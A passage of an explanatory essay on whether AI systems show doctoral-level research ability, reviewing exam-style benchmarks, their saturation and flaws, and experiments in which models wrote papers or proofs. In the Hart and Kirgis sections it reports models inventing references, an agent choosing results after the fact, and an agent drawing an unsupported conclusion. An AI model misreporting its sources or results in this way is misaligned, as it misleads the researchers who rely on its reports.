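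Research ability and new results can therefore occur together or apart:

| | New results | No new results |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability | A scientist who has planned, carried out and published an original study | A model with a 1911 cutoff that rediscovers general relativity |
| No research ability | EQP, which proved the Robbins conjecture | A chatbot that can only repeat textbook answers |

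### Whether language models only recombine

Some people think that language models cannot produce anything new because they only recombine what they were trained on. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* gives a simple version of this view, in which language models cannot write about breakthroughs that have not happened, because no text about them exists, and can at best repeat or combine researchers' predictions. The article quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking a super-smart AI in ancient Greece how to land on the Moon. The AI replies that nobody can, because the Moon is "a god floating in the sky".

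Most people in ancient Greece might have said the same, so the example does not distinguish AI from humans. The general argument also goes too far, because a text can combine familiar words and methods and still state something new, as the multiplication does. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If they did this by recombining existing work, then recombination can produce new results.

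Human theses also combine familiar things, as when a student takes a method from one country and uses it in another. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three kinds of creativity, and gives the example of a physicist who compares an atom to the solar system. The second kind explores what is possible within an existing style of thought, as when a chemist looks for new molecules of a known type. The third transforms the style itself, so that people can think things that were previously inconceivable.

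Boden also gives a reason to take the objection seriously. She writes that a computer can easily combine ideas at random, but that a valuable combination needs an intelligible link between the ideas, and someone has to evaluate it. An AI would then need to recognise which of its combinations are worth keeping, which resembles the fourth part of research ability, judging the result.

A more careful version of the objection concerns only transformative ideas. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy accepts that language models can derive conclusions from rules, find patterns in data, and choose the most plausible explanation from a known set, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He denies that they can invent a kind of explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

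His example is again general relativity. AI models typically learn by reducing the error between their predictions and reality, but in Einstein's time Newton's theory fitted the measurements extremely well. One small anomaly in Mercury's orbit remained, and astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that an AI built to reduce errors would have done the same. Einstein got further by imagining what a freely falling person would feel, which Zahavy thinks required experience of having a body.

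This argument has a gap, because Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity before anyone had new measurements. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that compared the two theories could have noticed the conflict. Resolving it is much harder than noticing it, so Zahavy may be right about the final leap, but very few people with PhDs have made such a leap. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and a comparable derivation in a less explored area might well be enough for a thesis.

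Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, sees a different weakness. He writes that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" more than an A+ student who can answer everything. Lovitts's professors made a similar complaint about students who had excellent grades but struggled to find a question of their own. If Wolf is right, a language model could be good at most of research and still need people to choose what to work on.

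Albalak and colleagues cite several studies which found that models' scientific ideas were less original than people's and stayed close to familiar research directions. They suggest that training causes this, because rewarding a model for an original answer makes it more likely to give similar answers again, and those answers are then less original.

To get around this, they trained a separate model to write short guidance for the model that answers. With this guidance, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers to each request were novel, good and different from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. The requests were open-ended prompts, not research problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about discovery. But it suggests that some of the sameness comes from how developers train and prompt models, and that they can reduce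 it.

Developers train models to imitate text, but they also have them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. A model can then become more likely to use a method that works, even if no human ever wrote it down. This argument is strongest in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick, and weaker in fields where each check takes months in a laboratory.

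### When a lack of results counts against the ability

The best way to defend the three-step argument is to drop the claim that new results are part of the meaning of research ability, and argue instead that it is hard to believe in an ability to do original work if it never produces any. If someone claims they can run a four-minute mile but has never come close despite years of training on a good track, other people are entitled to stop believing it. Albalak and colleagues express similar impatience with AI after billions of dollars of spending, asking "Where are the cured diseases, the revolutionary new technologies".

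The objection is strong when an AI has had a fair chance. This means that its users have given it open problems about as hard as those doctoral students solve, the data and equipment it needs, and enough time, and that someone has checked its work. Most doctoral students who have all this produce a passable thesis, so if an AI repeatedly failed under the same conditions, it would be reasonable to conclude that it lacked the ability. The number of failures needed to conclude this depends on how often a system with the ability would succeed. Curing a disease is too much to ask, because a doctorate does not require it.

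If Albalak and colleagues are right that little of what humanity knows is still new to a model, the defence is stronger. A student cut off from the literature might spend years rediscovering known results, but a model with access to most published knowledge would be less likely to, since much of what it worked out for itself would be new to everyone.

New results are good evidence of research ability for the same reason, though the narrow systems show that the strength of this evidence varies. One proof in one branch of algebra is weak evidence, because a program that only manipulates equations can find it. Results in several unrelated fields would be much stronger evidence if the AI chose the questions and checked its answers without human corrections, because it is hard to see how a system without research ability could produce such results.

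The claim is therefore defensible as a prediction. If an AI can research independently at the level of a person with a PhD, and has suitable open questions, adequate tools and enough attempts, it will probably produce some new results. Most are likely to be modest, as most theses are, and none needs to be something a human couldn't have done.

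## What exam-style benchmarks can show

Before people can predict new results from an AI's research ability, they need evidence that it has that ability. AI companies have mostly offered exam scores. OpenAI used GPQA to support its "PhD-level" claim for o1. Models soon did well on the existing exams, so researchers have since written harder ones.

### How researchers build the exams

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), released in November 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people with PhDs. The developers tested the questions on other experts in the subject and on skilled people from outside it, who could search the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The test is called "Google-proof" because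 searching the web did not make up for the outsiders' lack of training. AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 of the hardest questions.

Grading this multiple-choice test takes no expertise. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a version in which software shuffles the options, the AI writes one letter to a file, and a program compares it with the correct letter. Because the program checks only the letter, a correct guess gets the same score as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning.

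*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. The rest need a short, exact answer, which another AI model compares with the correct one.

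Contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could generally submit it only if the models failed. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. GPT-4o first scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low partly because contributors had used both models to screen the questions, so they exaggerate how far the models were behind experts.

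The research institute Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take several days. A program checks the final answer. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private, so most models are unlikely to have been trained on them. OpenAI's models could be an exception, because the company funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions.

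### How quickly the scores rose

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an expert score of 70% (Artificial Analysis gives a slightly lower expert score) and reports that GPT-5.2 reached 92% two years later. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. LLM Reference, a website that collects scores, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% on its *GPQA* page and credits the figure to a test by Epoch AI on 17 October 2026. The difference of 0.1 percentage points between the two models is meaningless, because one question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a point. Researchers call a benchmark like this *saturated*, because the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

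Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. In July 2025, the best score was 6.3%, from OpenAI's o4-mini, and most leading models solved nothing, according to Leon Oliver Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). Epoch AI later recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026, the scores were 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch still keeps private.

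At the launch, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch agreed after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 in Tier 4. The change of version explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right in July 2025, a score of 6.3% on the whole set would have been only about 11% on the rest.

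OpenAI's access to the problems does not seem to explain the rise either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it did not. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. However, the samples are small, and GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, scored 25.3%. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 57.2%, behind several of Anthropic's Claude models.

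### Answers that are not in the key

All three exams have an answer key, so somebody already knows the answer to each question. A correct answer therefore cannot be a new result, however hard the question is.

Even when a question in Humanity's Last Exam is based on a contributor's own unpublished experiments, the contributor already knows the answer. A model that answers correctly may have worked out something it never read, and its answer would be what Boden calls psychologically creative. A model might also reach a known answer by a new method, which can be a real contribution in mathematics, but the grading program would not credit the method because it checks only the answer.

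An AI can lose points on an exam-style benchmark for finding something new. Suppose a chemist writes a question about why a reaction gives an unexpected product, and the answer key contains the accepted explanation. If an AI finds that this explanation is wrong and gives the right one, it loses the point.

Some correct answers to Humanity's Last Exam may already have been marked wrong, because its answer key contains errors. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions or their answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert counted as disagreement. Some of the dissenters were wrong, for instance because they did not know of a decades-old paper that settled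 the matter.

In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and people then checked them. A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have lost the point, even though it had found an answer that the problem's author had missed.

The rules for writing questions also exclude much of what makes research difficult. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions and requires every question to be solvable and unambiguous. Anyone who takes the exam therefore knows that each question has an answer that someone has already found. A doctoral student may spend a year on a question without knowing whether it has an answer or whether it is the right question to ask.

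*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam developers' paper, says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

FrontierScience, which Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI, comes closer to research. Its Olympiad tier has 100 short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches from international science competitions. Its Research tier has 60 questions, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology, written by doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Each is meant as a piece of a larger research problem and should take at least three to five hours.

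Each research question has a ten-point *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. One question is about the effects of modifying certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of a phthalocyanine, a molecule that chemists use as a dye. An answer earns one point for explaining that chemists traditionally make the whole ring in a single step, which gives them little control over those atoms. It earns half a point if it only mentions that the traditional method has limits. An answer needs at least seven points to count as a success.

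Wang and colleagues write that AI grades did not differ meaningfully from human ones, but their grader, GPT-5, also graded its own answers.

In the first evaluation, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 77% of the Olympiad questions and 25% of the research questions. GPT-5, an older model, did equally well on the research questions. These figures are from around the end of 2025, so they are poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra and other recent models.

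The models' scores also cannot be compared with a human score, because Wang and colleagues did not give the test to people. A score of 25% therefore does not mean a quarter of the way to PhD level. A plasma physicist would probably fail the question about dyes, and another dye chemist might lose points for omitting something the question's author happened to think important. Miles Wang, who led the work, told TIME that finding such specialised experts reliably was expensive and slow.

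TIME showed one of the questions, about waves in plasma, to Tom Ashton-Key, a doctoral researcher in plasma physics at Imperial College London. He said that the mathematics for a similar analysis had taken him about three weeks, but that he spent only 5–10% of his time on questions like this. This is only one student's estimate, but it suggests that an AI could do very well on the Research tier without showing that it can do most of a doctoral student's work.

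Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions test reasoning more than the ability to come up with ideas. The questions also involve no laboratory work. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME he expected the benchmark to be "not that informative" about when models would be useful in research, though he thought it was very hard for any benchmark to do better.

A rubric is just a longer answer key. It can give a model points for good reasoning that the question's author foresaw, but not for finding a correct mechanism that the author never considered.

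### Why the same score can mean less for an AI

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability people say it measures. GPQA has good construct validity as a test of answering hard science questions, but its validity as a test of research ability is in doubt.

A person's score on GPQA's chemistry questions is a fairly reasonable guide to their research experience. Someone who can answer most of the questions has usually spent years in a chemistry department, and has probably run experiments that failed, heard colleagues criticise their results and written up their work. GPQA tests none of this, but an employer could guess at it from the score because the knowledge and the experience usually come together in people.

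A language model gets the knowledge that GPQA tests from its training, without spending years in a university department. It may also pick up other research skills, but a GPQA score is much weaker evidence of those skills in a model than in a person. A reader of Computational Complexity similarly argued that exams test understanding in humans because humans cannot remember much without understanding it. A model can store far more text than a person can, so its exam results are weaker evidence of understanding.

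Even in people, exam performance is only loosely linked to research ability, as the struggles of some straight-A students in Lovitts's interviews suggest. Exams distinguish trained chemists from outsiders better than they distinguish good researchers from bad ones.

GPT-6 Astra scores about 30 points higher on GPQA than the experts did, so if GPQA did measure research ability, the model would be a much better researcher than the average person with a PhD. The same model gets only 57% on Humanity's Last Exam. Errors in the answer key explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. Whether an AI's exam scores are "PhD-level" therefore depends a great deal on the exam.

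Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well models recognise when they might be wrong, a skill that researchers need. Models state their confidence in each answer, and a well-calibrated model is right half the time when it reports 50% confidence. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports calibration errors of 73% to 89% for the first models, which often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The error for GPT-5 was 50%. A researcher who misjudged their own reliability this badly would waste months on false leads. Newer models may have improved further.

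Memorisation is another possible problem. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The organisers keep a second set private to check for this.

Models can solve hard, clearly stated problems that take specialists hours or days. Memorization doesn't explain all of their scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 Tier 4 problems that neither the public nor OpenAI had seen.

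### Why mathematics may be different

Solving hard problems is a large part of a mathematician's job. A doctoral student often gets a problem from an adviser and then spends most of the next few years looking for a method and making it work. FrontierMath tests both skills. A text-only exam also covers more of a mathematician's work than of a chemist's.

FrontierMath is much better evidence of research ability than GPQA. An AI that solves FrontierMath problems in many branches of mathematics has a good part of what a doctoral student needs, and in more branches than any one student.

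However, whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem has already solved it, so it is within reach of known methods. A system can also get the final answer right without a proof that other mathematicians can follow, which a thesis requires. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems. Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Many of those problems are probably harder than a typical thesis problem, so Astra's score does not show that it is below doctoral level, but it does show that near-perfect exam results do not carry over to open problems in general.

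### An oral exam on recent papers

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gave GPT-5 an oral exam, which he described in a post at Computational Complexity. He thought that knowing facts mattered little, because people can always look them up. An oral exam needs no answer key, and the examiner can ask why a step works or follow up on an answer that sounds memorised.

Fortnow would probably have given GPT-5 a passing grade, but he thought a good student might have worked harder to understand a paper intuitively and might later have extended it. He also used the more powerful GPT-5 Pro for the last question, which was about new research directions.

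The trial was informal: Fortnow was the only examiner, he knew he was questioning an AI, and he did not put the same questions to any students. His two papers on Dijkstra's algorithm appear to contradict each other, so reconciling them should be a good test of understanding, but a reader pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, so a model could learn from the text how to reconcile them. A more convincing version would be blind, like Collins's test on gravitational waves, and would include students' answers.

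Students commonly take such an exam before they write their thesis, so passing it shows that they are ready to start research. The result does not always predict how well they will do in research. Two readers of Fortnow's post recalled that Terence Tao, now one of the world's most celebrated mathematicians, had done badly in his oral exam, and one of them believed he had admitted he didn't prepare properly.

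The exams also differ in which of the five parts of research ability they involve. Only Fortnow's exam touches on choosing a question, and only where he asked about new directions.

| Exam | Parts of research ability involved | What the examiners provide |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Finding a method and carrying it out, on a small scale | The question and four possible answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Finding a method and carrying it out, on a small scale; judging the result, through stated confidence | A question with one short answer |
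| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Finding a method and carrying it out, on problems that can take a specialist days | A problem that they have already solved |
| FrontierScience, Research tier | Finding a method, carrying it out on paper and explaining it | A piece of a research problem |
| Fortnow's oral exam | Judging and explaining other people's results; a little of choosing a question | The papers and the questions about them |

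## Experiments that give AI systems research to do

Several teams have had an AI do a piece of research and asked experts to judge the result. This is a more direct test than an exam, where someone else has chosen the question and already knows the answer. In some of these experiments the AI only had to produce ideas, while in others it had to write a complete paper or prove a statement that mathematicians had only just proved themselves.

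### Research ideas before and after a trial

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues ran a large blind comparison of research ideas from an AI system and from human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that early studies often found AI ideas less feasible or less well grounded than human ones.

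A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess whether it will work. Suppose an AI suggests that a chatbot will make fewer factual mistakes if it first writes down three reasons its answer might be wrong. Only a trial on real questions can show whether the mistakes go down, however clever the idea looks on paper.

Si's team therefore ran a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned them ideas to carry out, some from experts and some from an AI. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, and the team compared these scores with those the same ideas had received before they were carried out. All scores were on a scale from 1 to 10.

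| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Once the projects were finished, ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the experts' ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI's ideas scored 6.00 as proposals and 4.13 as finished projects, while the experts' ideas scored 4.83 and 4.78. The team ruled out the researchers' changes to the AI's ideas as the cause. A more likely reason is that reviewers of a finished project can see experimental results, while reviewers of a proposal often speculate.

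The novelty score fell too, although carrying out an idea cannot change whether somebody had it before. The first score probably reflected, in part, how unfamiliar the proposal sounded. (Checking whether an idea is already in print is a separate problem.)

In the follow-up, the AI's ideas finished about two-thirds of a point below the experts' on effectiveness. That difference was not statistically significant when the team counted each idea once, so the study does not show that the AI's ideas were clearly worse. Models from 2024 could apparently propose projects that turned out almost as well as those of trained researchers, at least on topics people had set, though they were much better at making a project sound promising.

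### Whole papers and the weakness of peer review

The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, came up with ideas for small research projects, ran the experiments on a computer and wrote the papers. In 2025 three of its papers went through double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as the company had agreed beforehand.

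Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. They point to two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a company can submit many and announce only the successes. Sakana's figures do include the two papers that did not reach the threshold.

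One workshop paper out of three shows that an AI could take a small project from idea to text in 2025. But one workshop paper is far less than the two to four good journal articles that science examiners often expect from a thesis.

### A mini-paper under supervision

In *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?*, the mathematician Allen Hart (2025) asked ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to write a short paper on *reservoir computing*. In this method, researchers feed measurements of a changing system into a fixed network, the reservoir, and train only a simple predictor on the network's output. The task was closer to a supervisor's first assignment for a new student. Each model had to prove a result and repeat a published experiment with a variation. Hart gave them two of his own papers as background and recommended an argument to imitate.

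The reservoir in the assignment follows the rule

X<sub>t</sub> = AX<sub>t−1</sub> + C(measurement<sub>t</sub> + noise<sub>t</sub>)

where X<sub>t</sub> is the state of the reservoir at time t, and A and C are fixed grids of numbers. The models had to work out what X<sub>t</sub> looks like after a long time. To do so, one replaces X<sub>t−1</sub> with its own formula, then X<sub>t−2</sub>, and so on back to the start. This leaves three pieces. The effect of the starting state fades to nothing, because multiplying by A again and again shrinks it. The past measurements add up to the value that the reservoir would have had without noise. The past noise adds up to a random error, whose spread one can calculate.

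All four models did this fairly well. Claude also proved a formula for the spread of the error, which Hart had not asked for and which was in neither of his papers. But none of the models noticed that the argument only works if one can trace the measured system backwards in time, even though Hart's papers rely on this.

They made worse mistakes in the experiment, which was to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. This reservoir is linear, meaning that its output is always proportional to its input, so the predictor on top has to be nonlinear or the forecasts will fail. Only Grok built the predictor correctly. ChatGPT and Claude used a linear one, which is the usual choice in the field, but the paper Hart had given them used a neural network. Claude justified its choice with a theorem that did not apply to it. Gemini switched to a different kind of reservoir without explanation,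 so the proof no longer applied to its experiment.

All the code ran without debugging. Claude and ChatGPT invented the authors, dates and titles of some references, then corrected them after Hart complained.

Hart thought the papers were close to what a human researcher might produce in a few hours, but he was the only judge and had no human papers to compare them with. The models are also more than a year old. Their errors were failures to judge the result, like those of a student who knows the standard method but does not check whether it fits the case.

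### Two unpublished questions and six days

Kirgis's team wanted a test with an open-ended question that had no answer online, and judges who knew the subject thoroughly. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet made them public. The team gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, and each group then reviewed the agent's paper on its question as it would any conference submission.

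One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, which would warn when such a model receives data unlike its training data. A hospital might want this warning if it used a model trained on adult patients and then started to admit children.

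The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit, and web access. It could also start copies of itself to help. The authors gave it no hints about promising approaches.

They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents had handled the engineering well. Without help, they surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their co-authors for predictions before the experiment, and 9 of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to what the reviewers had first tried themselves.

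The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The detector agent dropped all six approaches it considered within the first 14 hours, after small tests that mostly used data it had artificially altered. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could be built from the signals inside the model. Six failures do not show that a seventh attempt would fail, and the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, found the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked its results after the fact.

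The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and in about 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, along with trivial ones. A researcher with that much time left might have started again, but the agents added caveats, narrowed their claims and carried on. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

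The writing was also poor. Africa called it "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' own paper had 15.

Judged on the five parts of research ability, the agents could carry out experiments and find a first method. They failed to judge how much their evidence showed, to find another method when the first ones failed, and to explain the work clearly. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about why. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or held on to an early conclusion.

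Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result.

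The team repeated the detector question with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software. This agent did find a dataset with real changes, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again made no novel contribution. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

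NeurIPS also sets a higher standard than a doctorate does. It rejects most papers by people, and many successful theses contain nothing it would accept, so the rejections alone do not show that the agents are below doctoral level. The reasons for the rejections are stronger evidence, because a supervisor would have to correct the same problems by telling the student to use better data, start again or drop an unsupported claim.

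### Problems that mathematicians had just solved

Choosing a fair research problem for an AI is hard. If the answer has been published, the AI may find it by searching. If nobody knows the answer, the AI may fail because the problem is too hard for everyone, and people may need months to check a claimed success.

A problem that a mathematician has solved but not yet published is a useful middle case between problems with published solutions and unsolved ones. The AI can't look up the answer, but the testers know that one exists, roughly how long it is and how much work it took. If the AI succeeds, it has worked out something that was not in its training data. It has not necessarily added to human knowledge, though, and the problem was chosen to be one that a human can solve.

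*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on ten questions from the current work of eleven mathematicians. They published the questions in February and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Each answer took about five pages or less. Many of the results were *lemmas*, intermediate steps in a longer proof, and were too minor to publish on their own.

The organisers had tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both models confidently offered proofs, but the proofs held up for only two of the ten problems, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then spent a week on the problems with an unreleased model. It claimed five of its proofs were probably right and later raised the number to six, though mathematicians soon saw possible gaps in at least one.

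It is unclear how much of this was the model's own work. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. Nobody formally graded the February answers.

### Two rounds with referees

For the next round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system received ten new problems, had 24 hours and one attempt, and got no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if the editors judged it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. *Nature* called this the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading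 by mathematicians.

Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which worked from a single prompt.

The organisers tested five systems in October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models they used. The problems were again new, with solutions of up to 12 pages instead of 8. Referees now scored correctness separately on a scale from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results for all five systems and explains that an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

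| Round | System | Main underlying model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | (no harness) | 5 |
| June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | (no harness) | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
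| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil lost one June problem to a technical fault. The organisers thought the system might well have solved that problem, so *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The rounds had different problems and grading rules, so the rise from six to nine is only a rough measure of progress.

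Adding software around a model did not reliably help it solve more problems. In October ProofCouncil, which used Astra, solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost $1,888 compared with $36, according to First Proof (2026). MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer than Astra alone. In June UCLA's harness solved the same number of problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost about 40 times as much.

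Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every answer. Results from the best AI systems are therefore weak evidence of what AI in general can do.

### How hard the problems were, and for whom

Before the June test, most of the contributors estimated how hard their problems were for people. These estimates poorly predicted what the AI systems could do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Two of the systems solved it with essentially no flaws. None solved Larry Guth's geometry problem, which had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time.

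Another contributor, Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, thought a strong doctoral student in their third or fourth year might need two or three weeks to solve his problem. No system passed it. The same models had solved a problem that took two professional mathematicians months, so in June 2026 they did not match any single level of mathematician.

Whether an AI can solve a problem may depend more on how closely the problem resembles published work than on how long it takes a person. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best on problems similar to results in the literature. China Science Daily reported that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from published work but not necessarily harder. In the same article, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that the AI had sometimes missed one clever idea that the human solution needed.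 On other problems it had the right approach but could not complete the details.

The problems may also have been unusually hard for AI. The organisers tested several leading models on the candidate problems for June and used ten that none of the models had solved. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening lowered the first scores.

### What was new in the proofs

An AI can still get a new result from a solved problem by solving it a different way. This happened at least twice in June. In one case, ProofCouncil solved a problem about equations with random noise using an approach that the contributors had not, and along the way it proved something slightly stronger than they had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

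The other example concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the kept ones total at least p with probability at least p. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove that this holds for every p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and also for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9. The referees thought the second family was new.

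But ProofCouncil missed what Milojević and Sudakov considered their main idea, a link between this question and a famous conjecture about sums of numbers. The AI had found something apparently unknown about a small part of a question that people had chosen, and many theses contain contributions of this size.

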